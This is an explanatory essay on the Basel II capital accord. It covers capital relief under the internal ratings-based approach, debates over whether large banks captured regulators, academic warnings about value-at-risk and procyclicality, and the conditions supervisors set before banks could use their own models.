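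It made a fairer comparison using only banks that had calculated their requirements in two ways. Among large banks, requirements were 13.3% lower under the foundation IRB approach than under the standardised one, and 5.1% lower under the advanced approach than under the foundation one. Together these figures suggest that a large bank's requirement would fall by about 18% if it moved from the standardised to the advanced approach. However, about a third of the banks in the sample got no reduction from moving to the foundation approach.

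### The promise to keep total capital unchanged

The Basel Committee's promise to at least maintain the overall level of capital survived in a weaker form in the final accord, although Lall writes that the Committee's original objectives, including this one, were "nowhere to be seen" there. In the June 2004 text, the Committee said it might apply a scaling factor to "broadly maintain" total requirements while also giving banks a reason to adopt the advanced approaches. These two aims conflict unless requirements rise for banks that don't adopt those approaches.

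The Committee set the factor at 1.06, and a bank multiplies its risk-weighted assets for credit risk under the IRB approach by it. In the example above, this raises the two requirements from £5.57 million to £5.90 million and from £3.96 million to £4.20 million. The factor was mainly meant to make up for a late change in the formula. Until the third draft, banks had to hold capital against average losses as well as unexpected ones, and taking average losses out had lowered the total. The Committee calculated the factor from the QIS-3 results.

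Large banks' requirements fell by 6.8% in QIS-5 even with the 1.06 factor included. QIS-4 left the factor out, but multiplying the entire American requirement by 1.06 would still have left a fall of about 10%. The Basel Committee (2006) nevertheless kept the factor at 1.06 that May. It reasoned that good economic conditions had lowered the results by an amount it could not measure, and that the data were still uncertain.

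That is a fair objection to treating the 6.8% as permanent, since American regulators thought requirements on some kinds of loans could move by 20% or more over an economic cycle. But it also meant that, apart from temporary floors, the new rules would start in good times by requiring less capital than the old ones. The Committee relied on supervisors to make sure banks stayed well capitalised when conditions worsened.

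### What the relief was worth to shareholders

Suppose the new rules let a bank replace £4 million of shareholders' money behind the £100 million loan with borrowing at 3%. The bank pays £120,000 more in interest each year. If it can deduct this from its taxable profit at a tax rate of 25%, it saves £30,000 in tax. A manager who believes that shareholders require a 12% return however much the bank borrows will instead calculate the saving as the difference between 12% and 3% on £4 million, which is £360,000 a year before tax. On £100 billion of similar loans, the two savings would be £30 million and £360 million a year.

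Economists disagree mainly about the larger figure. If Admati and colleagues are right that shareholders require a higher return as a bank borrows more, most of the £360,000 compensates shareholders for extra risk.

Banks gain more from holding less capital when their lenders expect a government rescue, and lenders had good reason to expect one. Kaufman (2003), in *Basel II*, observes that governments in almost all countries had protected the creditors of large failing banks, so few lenders had a reason to watch the risks. A 1991 law restricted such rescues in the United States, but it had not been tested, because no very large bank had failed since.

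An FDIC paper sets out the opposing concern that if rules artificially depress banks' return on equity, investors will move their money to other financial firms or other industries. Banks could then lend less, though how much less depends on the same disputed question of whether investors accept a lower return from a safer bank.

Banks in the United States could not have used all of the relief, because American law also sets a leverage ratio, a minimum amount of capital as a share of total assets, without risk weights. A bank needed 5% to count as "well capitalized", while the FDIC's low-LGD estimate of the average IRB requirement was only 3.85% of assets. Kaufman wrote that lower requirements were apparently the advanced approach's "major appeal" to the largest banks, but that the leverage ratio would still constrain them.

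### Could anyone tell relief from accuracy?

Banks argued publicly that requirements should match the capital they themselves thought a loan needed, which they called economic capital. On this view, a lower requirement on a safe loan is more accurate. Zamorski accepted the argument, writing that a system based on banks' internal ratings should be more sensitive to risk and so reduce the arbitrage that the 1988 weights had encouraged.

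But this argument is mainly about how requirements should differ between loans. The Committee could have raised the scaling factor until the average requirement was the same as before, and safe loans would still have needed less capital than risky ones. Banks could reply that if requirements were too high overall, they would still gain by moving loans off their books. The FDIC paper answers that even a perfectly accurate bank model produces a capital figure that is too low for a regulator, because the bank calculates what it needs for its own purposes and its failure would also harm the wider economy.

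Not all of the relief came from banks' estimates. Mortgages contributed most to the fall in requirements in QIS-5, and large banks' mortgage requirements fell by 28% even under the standardised approach, where the Basel Committee set the weights. For IRB banks, the Committee fixed the mortgage correlation at 15%. Banks influenced this figure indirectly, because the Committee derived its correlations for household lending partly from large banks' own economic capital figures and partly from supervisors' records of past losses. The FDIC's researchers called the low mortgage requirements "a heavy bet" on mortgages' good record continuing.

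The most direct evidence on banks' estimates came from a follow-up to QIS-4. The American agencies asked several banks for their risk estimates on large company loans they had made jointly. The resulting capital requirements varied significantly, and some banks' were consistently lower than others'. Because the loans were the same, part of the relief at the lowest banks must have come from their methods or data. The comparison could not establish which estimates were right, and it would take years of default records to find out. A bank with 200 borrowers should see an average of one default a year if their probability of default is 0.5%, and one every two years if it is 0.25%. Several years with few or no defaults would be consistent with either figure, but using the lower one would reduce the capital requirement by more than a quarter from the start.

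## Was Basel II a case of regulatory capture?

Large banks gained from Basel II, but an industry can benefit from a rule without having controlled the people who wrote it. Under Lall's definition, regulators are captured when the firms they regulate have de facto control of them and use it to enrich themselves at society's expense. The fall in capital requirements is evidence that the banks gained, but control is harder to show. Commain (2022) studied lobbying over 29 issues in Basel III, the accord that followed the 2008 crisis, and counts lobbying as influential only if the rule changed, the change was in the direction the lobbyists wanted, and the lobbying caused it. Most of the disagreement about Basel II is over whether lobbying caused the changes.

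In *The Political Economy of Basle II*, Griffith-Jones and Persaud use a looser definition. They describe "a capture of minds", in which bankers' superior expertise and information persuade regulators to see things their way. They suggest looking for a mismatch between what the rules address and the market failures they ought to address. But an honest mistake would produce the same mismatch. This kind of capture is also very hard to distinguish from reliance on expertise, because regulators are sometimes right to listen to someone better informed.

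### Arriving first

Lall argues that whoever reaches the regulators first has the most effect on a proposal, because regulators and banks invest more in it as it develops and it becomes steadily harder to abandon. Lall expects the first to arrive to be those with the best information about the agenda, usually obtained through personal contacts, and in this case that was the IIF. The Basel Committee's procedures helped the IIF, since the Committee met in private and kept no public record of which outside interests it had consulted.

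The theory applies only where negotiators don't have to get their agreement approved at home. If legislators can reject a deal, groups that missed the negotiations have a second chance to change it. Lall accepts that legislatures usually had to endorse the Committee's agreements, but argues that the subject was too technical for them to have real control. This argument understates the influence of domestic politics, which led to concessions for small companies in Germany and small banks in the United States.

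A later version of the theory explains where the contacts came from. Lall's *Timing as a source of regulatory influence* argues that officials seek out people who understand global markets in detail, and that few people outside the largest financial firms do. This is plausible, but it makes the role of timing harder to isolate. If the large banks reached officials first because they knew the most, their knowledge might have persuaded officials even if they had arrived later.

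Lall's choice of cases is also a problem. The 2011 article compares proposals with outcomes for four provisions (internal ratings, the charge for derivatives risk, value-at-risk models and securitisation), and the banks won all four. It leaves out the charge for operational risk, which the banks fought unsuccessfully. It also treats internal ratings as an unqualified success for the banks, which had asked the Committee to recognise their credit risk models, although the Committee had turned down the full models. With only wins in the sample, the article cannot show whether early arrival distinguishes wins from losses.

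Lall's arguments against two other theories are stronger. The political scientist Duncan Wood thinks the United States used its power to shape the accord on behalf of American banks. Lall replies that Congress attacked American regulators for disadvantaging regional banks, and that the accord favoured large banks of every nationality. Other scholars think banks got their way because they could threaten to move their business elsewhere. But more than 100 countries had adopted the 1988 Accord by the early 2000s, and almost all of them planned to adopt its successor, so banks had few other places to move their business.

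### Access that did not always work

In *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation*, Kevin Young (2010) studied lobbying campaigns over Basel II at the international level and in Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. He combined a close reconstruction of events with statistical regression and a technique for finding combinations of circumstances that tend to produce a given outcome. He found several important cases of influence, but influence required several conditions to be present together, and that combination was "highly fragile". Conflict among businesses strongly affected a campaign's chances. The campaign on securitisation fits this well, since the industry forums and the IIF were all asking for lower risk weights.

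*Transnational regulatory capture* (Young, 2012) draws on archives and interviews with participants. It concludes that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the people writing the accord but could not always use it to influence the rules, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. Stricter rules count against the capture account, but less than they seem to, because a large bank may welcome a strict rule that costs its smaller competitors more.

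Goldbach's count, in which the Committee rejected more of the transnational banks' proposals than it adopted, comes from a comparison of nine types of actor. Goldbach scored a proposal as a success if the final text matched the actor's position, and as a failure if the text went against it. These were the three most active:

| Actor | Proposals adopted | Proposals rejected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
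| Basel Committee | 28 | 17 | 62% |
| US regulators | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Transnational banks | 17 | 26 | 40% |

German banks got only two minor items. These figures don't suggest that the banks or the United States controlled the outcome. But they only show whether an actor's position matched the text, not whether the actor caused the match. If the Committee took an idea from the IIF and then published it in a draft, the idea would count as a success for both.

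Goldbach concludes that two kinds of coalition shaped the accord simultaneously. In one, politicians and firms from the same country sought an advantage for their country. In the other, international banks and regulators sought common rules. He also argues that a group that raised enough alarm at home could still change the text late in the negotiations, because the Committee needed unanimity. This explains the German concession better than Lall's theory does.

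### The supervisors' own reasons

The public-interest account is that supervisors adopted internal ratings to stop banks from getting around the 1988 weights. Blom describes a version by the sociologist Sven Kette, who argues that modern finance had become too complex to understand from outside, so supervisors learned a better method by talking to banks.

Lall rejects a similar account for two reasons. The first is that the Committee relied heavily on private advice instead of its own expertise. That is partly true, but the Committee ran its own test of trading models and kept control of the credit risk formula. The second is that Basel II left banks with too little capital. That result doesn't establish the supervisors' motives, because people acting in the public interest can also write a bad rule.

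The regulators' reliance on private advice also doesn't settle whether they were captured. Wann (2010), in *Global financial governance and the question of influence*, treats influence as an exchange in which regulators want firms' capabilities for their own policy purposes and firms supply them to affect the outcome. Both sides can get something they want without either controlling the other.

In *Banking on Basel* (2008), Daniel Tarullo, who later joined the Federal Reserve's board, also gives supervisors an active role. In Blom's summary, Tarullo describes Committee members who were drawn into designing a theoretically ideal system through a process resembling groupthink, which shut out other options and was driven mainly by the Federal Reserve and the private sector. Tarullo criticises both commercial and bureaucratic interests and concludes that the detailed rules were a poor basis for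 an international agreement. Blom finds this account somewhat centred on the United States, but similarly reports that people involved in the negotiations were reluctant to voice doubts about models. If Tarullo is right, the supervisors could have been sincere and free to refuse, and still have failed to consider the alternatives properly.

The public-interest account explains the decision to replace the old weights better than it explains the terms of the new ones. Encouraging better systems might justify some capital relief, but it is much harder to see a public benefit in giving large banks lower weights than small ones for the same top-rated securitised loans.

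### Do regulators side with their largest bank?

The most systematic data come from Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*. They compared the positions of national regulators with those of each country's largest bank on 30 issues on which the Basel Committee consulted, eight from Basel II and 22 from Basel III. They covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Japan, and added the European Union for Basel III.

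Their data on regulators' positions come mostly from reports in Risk.net, a trade publication, which they think came from leaks by Committee staff or members of its working groups. They filled gaps from parliamentary papers, testimony, newspapers and, for some Basel II issues, Goldbach's coding. They describe the data as leaked voting records, but the Committee has never taken a vote. For the banks, they read the published responses to each consultation and scored them from −2 for strong opposition to 2 for strong support.

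| Position of the country's largest bank | Cases | Regulator objected |
|---|---|---|
| Objected more strongly than large banks abroad | 36 | 28 (78%) |
| Objected about as strongly as large banks abroad | 83 | 8 (10%) |
| Did not object | 53 | 0 |

Regulators never objected unless their largest bank did, and seldom objected unless that bank stood to lose more than its foreign rivals. After allowing for differences between countries and issues, each one-step increase in the bank's opposition raised the estimated probability of an objection by 30 percentage points. The views of small banks made no difference once the largest bank's position was taken into account. But those views were measured through national associations such as the American Bankers Association, which large banks also belong to.

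Haselmann and colleagues found that regulators followed the largest bank just as closely in countries where small banks have a larger share of the market. If regulators sided with the largest bank simply because its failure would do the most damage, we would expect them to follow it less closely in those countries.

The study also covers about 1,500 speeches that regulators gave between 2009 and 2016. Software picked out the sentences about financial regulation and counted their positive and negative words. After the Committee published a proposal that a country's largest bank opposed, the share of speeches favouring regulation fell by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points among that country's regulators. Their tone on other subjects did not change. One German regulator went from supporting to opposing a floor under the capital requirements that models produce.

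On issues that divided the large banks of different countries, speeches were closer to the largest bank's position if the speaker had worked at a large bank for more than five years, and closer still after ten. Across all issues, the difference was not statistically significant.

The authors judged that the Committee had delayed, weakened or dropped 11 of the 30 proposals. Going by their figures, these included all eight proposals that divided the large banks and only three of the other 22. They conclude that the evidence favours capture over public interest, but concede that they cannot clearly separate the possible explanations.

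These results are better evidence of regulators protecting national champions than of international banks controlling the Committee. If united banks could dictate to the Committee, regulators would have objected most often when large banks everywhere did, but they objected in only 10% of those cases. Koetter (2021), commenting on an earlier draft of the study in *Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, gives a possible reason: the data begin with the published consultation, and the proposal may already reflect earlier talks between banks and regulators. The dispute over Basel II centres on such talks. Koetter adds that regulators may simply be learning from the consultation, and that the sample is small.

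The economist Takeo Hoshi suggests in *Comments on "The Political Economy of Financial Regulation"* (2023) that a bank and its regulator may receive similar information and independently reach the same view. He also points out that weakening a bad proposal is a correction. The finding about former bankers counts somewhat against his first point, but it comes entirely from speeches given after Basel II was finished.

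The coding raises further doubts. The study counts a regulator as not objecting if it found no report of an objection. If journalists were more likely to report a regulator's objection when a large bank was also complaining, the match between regulators' and large banks' objections would look closer than it was. The study also counts the floor on modelled requirements as a failed proposal, although the Committee later adopted one in Basel III.

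The study covers only eight Basel II issues, three of which were diluted, and no Basel II speeches. It found no case in which a country's largest bank favoured a proposal, so it can show how banks resisted rules they disliked, but it can't explain how the Committee came to adopt internal ratings, which the banks had asked for. The study appears to have remained a working paper. *Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023), a later conference presentation, gave the same main estimates.

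### What the banks did not win

The large banks failed to get their full credit risk models accepted, stop the charge for operational risk, or escape the scaling factor. The operational risk charge alone cancelled much of the relief on credit risk.

A regulator under the industry's control, which is what Lall means by capture, would not have imposed costs like these. But the industry's defeats don't show that the public interest prevailed, because lobbyists often ask for more than they expect to get, and large banks' capital requirements still fell overall in the later studies. After the Committee accepted internal ratings, it resisted mostly over how much capital to add to the results, and much less over whether banks should supply the estimates at all.

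There is good evidence that large banks had earlier and closer access to the Committee than anyone else, and used it to help put internal ratings on the agenda and to help write the rules. There is also good evidence that lobbying lowered requirements in particular provisions, above all those on securitisation. Whether the banks controlled the accord as a whole is still disputed, but their defeats make it unlikely. Nobody has established how different Basel II would have been if the supervisors had written it without them.

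## Who warned against internal models, and why did the warnings not prevail?

The most technical warnings came from academics. In May 2001, after a conference at the London School of Economics, seven researchers responded to the Basel Committee's call for comments on its second draft. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) argued that the new rules could cause crises that would not otherwise happen, and urged the Committee to "reconsider before it is too late". Other academics had been objecting since 1999 through the shadow financial regulatory committees, groups of independent experts who comment on the work of official regulators. These academics were more worried that banks would manipulate the models, and they proposed an alternative.

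### Risk that banks create for one another

Most risk models assume that a bank's actions don't affect the risk it is forecasting, just as a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. But a bank that expects prices to fall may sell, and its sale pushes prices down a little. In calm markets this hardly matters, because other banks take a different view and buy. In a crisis, banks with similar models see the same rise in risk and try to sell the same assets at once. Prices fall further, measured risk rises again, and the banks have to sell more. Economists call this risk endogenous, because the people in the market create it themselves.

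Daníelsson and colleagues gave the example of October 1998, when the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days. Many banks and funds had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets, and when the dollar weakened after Russia's default, they all tried to get out of the same position. *On the Feasibility of Risk Based Regulation* (Daníelsson, 2003) added figures for the 1987 stock market crash. Investors had between $60 billion and $90 billion, only about 3% of the market's value, in "portfolio insurance", a strategy that limits losses by selling as prices fall. The market fell 10% in the last three trading days before the crash, and the strategy called for sales of $12 billion. Investors sold only $4 billion, which left most of the selling for Monday.

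Capital rules didn't cause either episode, so the two cases show that selling can lead to more selling, but not that regulation makes it worse. For that, the LSE group relied on a theoretical model by Daníelsson and Jean-Pierre Zigrand, in which some investors are bolder than others and normally buy when prices fall. A VaR limit stops the bold investors from buying just when the cautious ones have to sell, so prices fall further and trading sometimes breaks down altogether. But in the same model, as Daníelsson acknowledges, tight enough limits can reduce or even eliminate the danger that excessive risk-taking brings down the whole system. The model therefore identifies a real harm from VaR rules, but doesn't establish that the harm outweighs the benefit.

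### What value-at-risk leaves out

The group also objected to VaR as a measure. VaR does not show how large the losses beyond it could be, so a bank with a VaR of $1 million could have a worst possible loss of $1.1 million or $100 million. A bank can exploit this by selling options that earn a small, steady income but cause a huge loss in a very rare event. If the event is rare enough, it has no effect on VaR.

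VaR can also rise when a bank spreads its money. Suppose two independent bonds each have a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise lose nothing. Each bond's VaR at the 95% level is 0, because the chance of a loss is below 5%. If the bank holds both, the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. That is above 5%, while the chance of losing more than 100 is only 0.16%, so the VaR of the pair is 100.

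| Holding | Chance of any loss | 95% VaR | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 4% | 0 | 80 |
| The two bonds' separate figures, added up | – | 0 | 160 |
| Both bonds together | 7.84% | 100 | 103.2 |

A bank with 200 to invest could therefore report a VaR of 0 by putting it all into one bond, although this would raise its chance of losing the whole 200 from 0.16% to 4%. The Committee's tripling of VaR wouldn't help, because three times zero is zero. The last column shows a measure without this flaw. It accounts for the size of extreme losses, and it is lower for the pair than the sum of the two bonds' separate figures.

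The problem doesn't arise when losses follow a bell curve or a similarly shaped distribution. Losses on loans look more like the example, because a lender usually loses nothing and occasionally loses a lot. But the objection was weaker for loans than Daníelsson and colleagues implied. Under the IRB approach, the Committee's formula sets a requirement for each loan and the bank adds up the requirements, so dividing the same money between two equally risky borrowers can't raise the total. The formula's weakness is that it ignores the danger of lending too much to a few borrowers.

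The group's complaint about data applied to the trading models. Common methods could give VaR figures that differed by a factor of five. Forecasts improved with long price histories, such as ten years, but the rules required only one year, and Daníelsson writes that most national supervisors did not let banks use more.

### Booms and recessions

Borrowers look safer in a boom, so if capital requirements follow measured risk, banks need less capital and can lend more when lending is already growing fast. They would then need more capital in a recession, when it is hardest to raise. Daníelsson and colleagues expected these swings, known as procyclicality, to be larger with banks' internal ratings than with agency ratings, because banks typically graded borrowers on their current condition.

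If a recession raised a company's probability of default from 0.5% to 1.3%, the final IRB formula would increase the capital requirement on a £100 million loan to it by 45%, from £5.57 million to £8.08 million. Under the 1988 Accord, the requirement would not have changed. Under the IRB formula, a bank that couldn't raise new capital would have to cut such lending by almost a third, even if it had made no losses.

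Researchers disagreed about how much this would matter in practice. The simulations in *Basel and procyclicality* suggested that the new accord might make the swings considerably worse. But *Basel II and business cycles* cites an earlier study that found no evidence of substantial extra swings in requirements, and another that found smaller swings when it assumed that banks actively manage their loan books.

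### Weak banks and a simpler rule

In *Improving the Basle Committee's New Capital Adequacy Framework* (1999), members of the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committees of Europe, Japan, and the U.S. argued that a bank in trouble has an incentive to underestimate its risk, because its shareholders have little left to lose and a lower estimate spares them from having to raise new capital. They accepted that letting banks measure their own risk could be an improvement, but only if regulators could credibly punish banks that consistently underestimated it. They doubted that regulators could, because the underestimate comes to light when the bank has already lost money and a fine would weaken it further. Kaufman, Litan and colleagues asked in *Reforming Bank Capital Regulation* (2000) who would pay the penalty if the bank was insolvent.

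The critics also distrusted the regulators. In the 1980s American authorities had let insolvent savings and loan associations stay open, hoping they would recover, and taxpayers eventually paid about $150 billion. The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, in *The Basel Committee's Revised Capital Accord Proposal* (2001), argued that complicated rules would make such leniency easier to hide.

The American committee proposed to replace risk weights with a higher leverage ratio and to make large banks issue subordinated debt, which a bank repays only after it has repaid its depositors and other lenders. The holders of this debt would lose money if the bank failed but gain nothing extra if its risks succeeded, so they would demand a higher interest rate whenever the bank took more risk. The bank would have to issue new debt regularly at the market rate, and a high rate would prompt supervisors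 to step in. Kaufman and colleagues pointed out that American banks had capital of about 15% of total assets before the government began insuring deposits, compared with about 8% in 2000.

A leverage ratio is harder to manipulate than a model, but it has a well-known fault. Because a bank needs the same capital for every asset, it has reason to buy the riskiest ones. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on the debt holders to prevent it. The international group was less sure of the plan. It found it hard to judge whether one uniform weight would distort lending more than several inaccurate ones, and suggested adding the debt requirement to the Basel rules.

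### Two prices for the same loan

In *The New Basel Capital Accord*, an IMF working paper, Kupiec (2001) examined the numbers in the second draft and warned that they could concentrate credit risk in the banks least able to measure it. Under the final rules, an IRB bank needs about £12 million of capital for a £100 million loan to an unrated company with a 5% probability of default, while a standardised bank needs £8 million. If the probability is 0.25%, the IRB bank needs about £4 million and the standardised bank still needs £8 million. IRB banks can therefore charge less for safe loans and standardised banks can charge less for risky ones, so the risky loans tend to go to the banks with the simpler systems.

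Kupiec also expected banks on the foundation approach to build up long-term loans to safe borrowers and hold too little capital against those loans. Under that approach, the regulator set the loan maturity used in the formula, so banks had no reason to prefer short loans. Other warnings concerned distorted prices in loan sales, distorted provisions for bad debts, and greater difficulty in dealing with failing banks.

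The Basel Committee changed its numbers after the consultation, but mostly for other reasons. According to its *Results of Quantitative Impact Study 2.5* (2002), it was testing new risk weights partly because it wanted the foundation approach to offer banks a "modest capital incentive". Such an incentive requires a gap between the two methods, which was Kupiec's main concern.

### How officials answered

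The officials' first argument was that the old rules no longer worked. Gordy and Howells write that large banks had evaded the 1988 Accord so successfully that their capital ratios under it were no longer reliable. If that was true, waiting for a better theory of risk was also risky, because regulators would have to keep using those ratios in the meantime.

Andrew Crockett, the general manager of the Bank for International Settlements, answered the critics in *Central banking, financial stability and Basel II* (Crockett, 2003). He said that a rule could not be both simple and sensitive to risk, and that banks with simple business could stay on the standardised approach. On booms and recessions, he replied that finance is procyclical with or without regulation, that the requirements were only minimums, and that banks should build up extra capital in good times. He said supervisors and investors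 would encourage them to do so.

Crockett understood the problem. In a lecture eight days earlier, *International standard setting in financial supervision* (2003), he warned that even prudent behaviour by individual firms can destabilise the system. He gave an example from the turmoil of 1998, when the VaR of the Bank for International Settlements' own securities doubled within a few weeks, although the bank had hardly changed what it held.

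The most specific reply to the argument about herding came from Ferguson (2002), the vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, in *Financial Engineering and Financial Stability*. He gave three reasons not to expect herding: Federal Reserve examiners had seen banks build their VaR models in very different ways, the banks also differed in their customers and appetite for risk, and managers used judgement as well as models. Daníelsson considered this the only official reply with any tangible evidence. Differences between models make it less likely that banks will all sell together, but they also mean that two banks can report different risks for the same portfolio, which was the problem with the Committee's 1994 test. Ferguson attributed the variety partly to the models' "early stage of development", so the variety might not last.

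Officials also found fault with the alternative. According to GlobalCapital's *Shadow Panel Aims At New Basle Standard, Lauds Sub Debt*, Myron Kwast, a senior Federal Reserve researcher, asked the American committee whether its own 6% minimum leverage ratio was just as arbitrary as the Basel proposal. George Kaufman, its co-chair, agreed that it was, but said the market made banks hold more than the minimum anyway. The number was arbitrary, but a bank couldn't lower it by changing its own estimates, which was the committee's main complaint about the Basel proposal. The Federal Reserve had already told Congress in January 2001 that it was setting subordinated debt aside for further study.

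The critics had also conceded a good deal. Daníelsson and colleagues called delegating risk assessment to banks "in principle, beneficial" and thought the draft went a long way towards fixing some of the old accord's main defects. The Committee could reasonably read this as a request for better models and more safeguards, and continue with its plan.

### Reasons that officials did not give

Timing partly explains why the warnings failed. The LSE group wrote in May 2001, more than a year after the Committee had begun to call internal ratings a key element of the accord. But the shadow committees issued their joint statement eleven days after the first draft appeared, when internal ratings still took up only a few paragraphs. Lall's theory that early arrivals have the most influence can't explain why the Committee did not follow the shadow committees' advice.

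The work already done probably mattered more over time. When the Committee postponed the accord in 2001, it said it remained strongly committed to the three pillars, as Investment Executive's *Basel Committee delaying implementation of accord* reported. By late 2003, according to Euromoney's *Full speed ahead for Basle II like it or not*, banks had to stop arguing about complexity and procyclicality and start preparing. They were each spending tens of millions of dollars on systems that would be much less useful if the Committee changed course.

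The critics also had no allies who stood to gain from their proposals. Higher capital requirements and compulsory debt would have cost large banks money, and the benefits would have gone to taxpayers, who don't organise around bank capital. The European committee did not accept members who worked for banks or regulators. Benink and Schmidt (2000), in *Towards a Regulatory Agenda for Banking in Europe*, regarded this independence as the basis of its credibility, but it also left the committee without a lobby. They add that the American committee seemed deeply sceptical of government regulation in general, which probably made it less persuasive to regulators.

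What happened after one official complained supports this explanation. John Hawke, who supervised national banks as US Comptroller of the Currency, called the third draft "mind-numbing in its complexity" (*OCC's Hawke Passes on Basel*, Bank Systems & Technology). The accord stayed complex, but small American banks, which had both a lobby and a sympathetic regulator, didn't have to use it. The explanation is still an inference, because nobody has shown that the Committee would have listened to the academics if a lobby had backed them.

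### Which warnings proved right?

Officials still dismissed the critics after the financial crisis began in 2007. Klaas Knot, who chaired the Basel Committee's group on risk management and modelling, told the journalist Wood in *Basel II backlash* that criticism came mainly from a "small band of outsiders" and that the crisis had happened under the old accord. The second point is a fair defence of the IRB approach, which few banks were using yet, but not of internal models in trading, where banks had been using their own VaR models for almost a decade. Knot even blamed the old rules for requiring less capital against credit risk in the trading book than elsewhere, but the Committee had introduced those trading rules when it first accepted internal models.

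The objection to VaR has held up best. In 2016 the Committee replaced VaR in its trading rules with the average loss beyond a threshold, the kind of measure in the last column of the bond table. The warning about self-reinforcing sales also fits what happened in 2007, when investors rushed to sell the same mortgage securities. But they had many reasons to sell, including loans they could not renew, so the crisis isn't clear evidence that VaR rules caused the rush.

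The Committee conceded the principle about booms and recessions when it added a capital buffer to Basel III, which national authorities can raise if credit grows quickly. It is less certain that the IRB approach itself did much damage. Andrew Kuritzkes, a consultant and another critic of Basel II, told Wood that banks generally held well over the minimum capital when the crisis began. This supports Crockett's point that requirements are only minimums, though the extra capital didn't prevent the crisis. Knot's assurance that banks would base their estimates of loss given default on a downturn was weaker, since few banks in the QIS-4 study had done so.

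That study also showed that the shadow committees were partly right. Kaufman and the other members of the American committee pointed out in 2006 that almost all the banks studied would have counted as undercapitalised under the American leverage ratio if they had cut their capital to the new minimum. They recommended the standardised approach as the least bad option because distressed banks would find it harder to manipulate. In December 2009 the Basel Committee proposed an international leverage ratio, according to Europe Economics' *The future of banking regulation*, but the Committee kept the risk weights. Compulsory subordinated debt looks less convincing in hindsight, because it can discipline banks only if its holders expect to lose money if the bank fails, and in 2008 governments rescued many large banks without imposing losses on those holders.

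The LSE group was wrong to dismiss operational risk. It argued that losses from fraud or system failures fall on one bank's owners and lenders and don't spread, so regulators had little reason to require capital against them. But a bank ruined by fraud still leaves other banks unpaid, and Daníelsson wrote two years later that a single failure can set off a domino effect. Such losses can also hit many banks at once, as they did after the crisis, when large banks paid heavy penalties for mis-selling mortgage securities and rigging interest rate benchmarks. The group was right that banks lacked the data to model these losses, and in 2017 the Committee decided to stop letting banks use their own models for them. The group also suspected that the capital charge for operational risk was meant to make up for lower requirements elsewhere, which is consistent with the American results in QIS-3, where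 the charge offset most of the relief on credit risk.

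## What did a bank have to show before it could use its own model?

A bank needed its supervisor's approval before it could use its own model to set its capital requirement. The Basel Committee set the conditions for credit risk models in 2004, and the European Union and the United States wrote them into their own rules with some changes. Most of the conditions concerned the bank's data, staff and procedures, which a supervisor could check much sooner than the model's estimates.

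### From application to permission

A bank first agreed a plan with its supervisor for which types of loan it would move to the IRB approach, and when. The Basel Committee expected the bank to extend the approach to its whole banking group eventually, apart from minor business, so that it couldn't use models only where they lowered its capital requirement. The bank could return to a simpler approach only with the supervisor's approval and in extraordinary circumstances, such as the sale of much of its lending business.

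The bank also needed at least five years of data for PD and seven for LGD and EAD on company loans, and five years for all three on household loans. It had to base its PDs on long-run average default rates and add a margin for error, which had to be larger where the data were poor. But when Basel II started, national supervisors could reduce the five-year minimum to two years for household loans and for company PDs under the foundation approach. The reduced minimum then rose by one year each year. A bank that started at the end of 2006 could therefore rely on data from 2005 and 2006, when few borrowers were defaulting.

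The people who validated a model had to be independent of the lending staff, but they could work for the bank. A separate credit risk control unit tested the ratings, but it also helped to design the models. The main check inside the bank by people who had not built the models was therefore a review of the whole system, which internal auditors or a similarly independent group carried out at least once a year. National supervisors could also demand an external audit, but the Committee did not require one.

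The bank also had to test how its capital requirement would change in bad conditions, but it chose the test itself, subject to the supervisor's review. The Committee did not require a worst case, and one of its examples was two consecutive quarters of zero growth, far milder than the recession that followed in 2008. The bank also had to have used broadly similar ratings in its own decisions for at least three years. The EU's version of the rules, *Minimum requirements for IRB Approach*, required it to grade each company borrower as part of approving the loan.

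The bank then had to complete a parallel run, calculating its requirement under both the new method and the 1988 Accord while the old figure still applied. The Basel Committee's *Consensus achieved on Basel II proposals* (May 2004) set the period at one year for banks adopting the foundation approach and two for those going straight to the advanced approach, which could use impact studies for part of that time. A parallel run can show whether a bank's systems work and how far its requirement would fall, but not whether the new figure is right, because the 1988 weights were too crude to check it against and a year or two is too short to test a PD.

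The supervisor could then refuse permission, grant it or grant it with conditions. The European Central Bank (ECB), which now supervises the largest banks in the euro area, describes how this works there in its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). The ECB can impose an obligation, which requires the bank to correct a fault by a deadline. It can also impose a limitation, which restricts the use of the model or raises its results until the bank has corrected the fault. If the bank doesn't comply, the ECB may revoke the permission. A bank also needs approval for any material change to its model. Otherwise it could win permission with a cautious model and then replace it with a less cautious one.

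In the United States, the largest banks had to apply. According to the Federal Reserve's *Advanced Approaches Capital Framework Implementation*, a bank with at least $250 billion of assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure generally had to adopt a written plan and complete a satisfactory parallel run of at least four consecutive quarters. The Federal Reserve then told the bank when to begin using the new method.

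### Limits on the savings

Supervisors also limited how far an approved model could lower a bank's requirement. Basel II's transitional floors were percentages of what the bank would have needed under the 1988 Accord: 95% in 2007 for banks on the foundation approach, then 90% in 2008 and 80% in 2009 for all IRB banks. Suppose a bank needed £8 billion under the old rules and its models gave £6 billion. Its requirement was £7.2 billion in 2008 and £6.4 billion in 2009, so it got 40% of the reduction in the first of those years and 80% in the second. The Basel Committee said it would keep the floors beyond 2009 if problems emerged. (Basel III later added a permanent output floor based on the standardised approaches.)

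Basel II also set minimums for individual estimates. A bank could not put a household borrower's probability of default below 0.03%, and during the first three years it could not put the loss given default (LGD) on mortgages below 10%. A bank whose own data suggested a mortgage LGD of 5% therefore needed twice the capital that its estimate implied.

The American leverage ratio was a further limit, because no model could change it. In 2013 American regulators set the minimum at 4% of assets for all banks, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. For banks subject to the model-based rules, they added a supplementary leverage ratio that covers a broader set of exposures (Federal Register, 2013).

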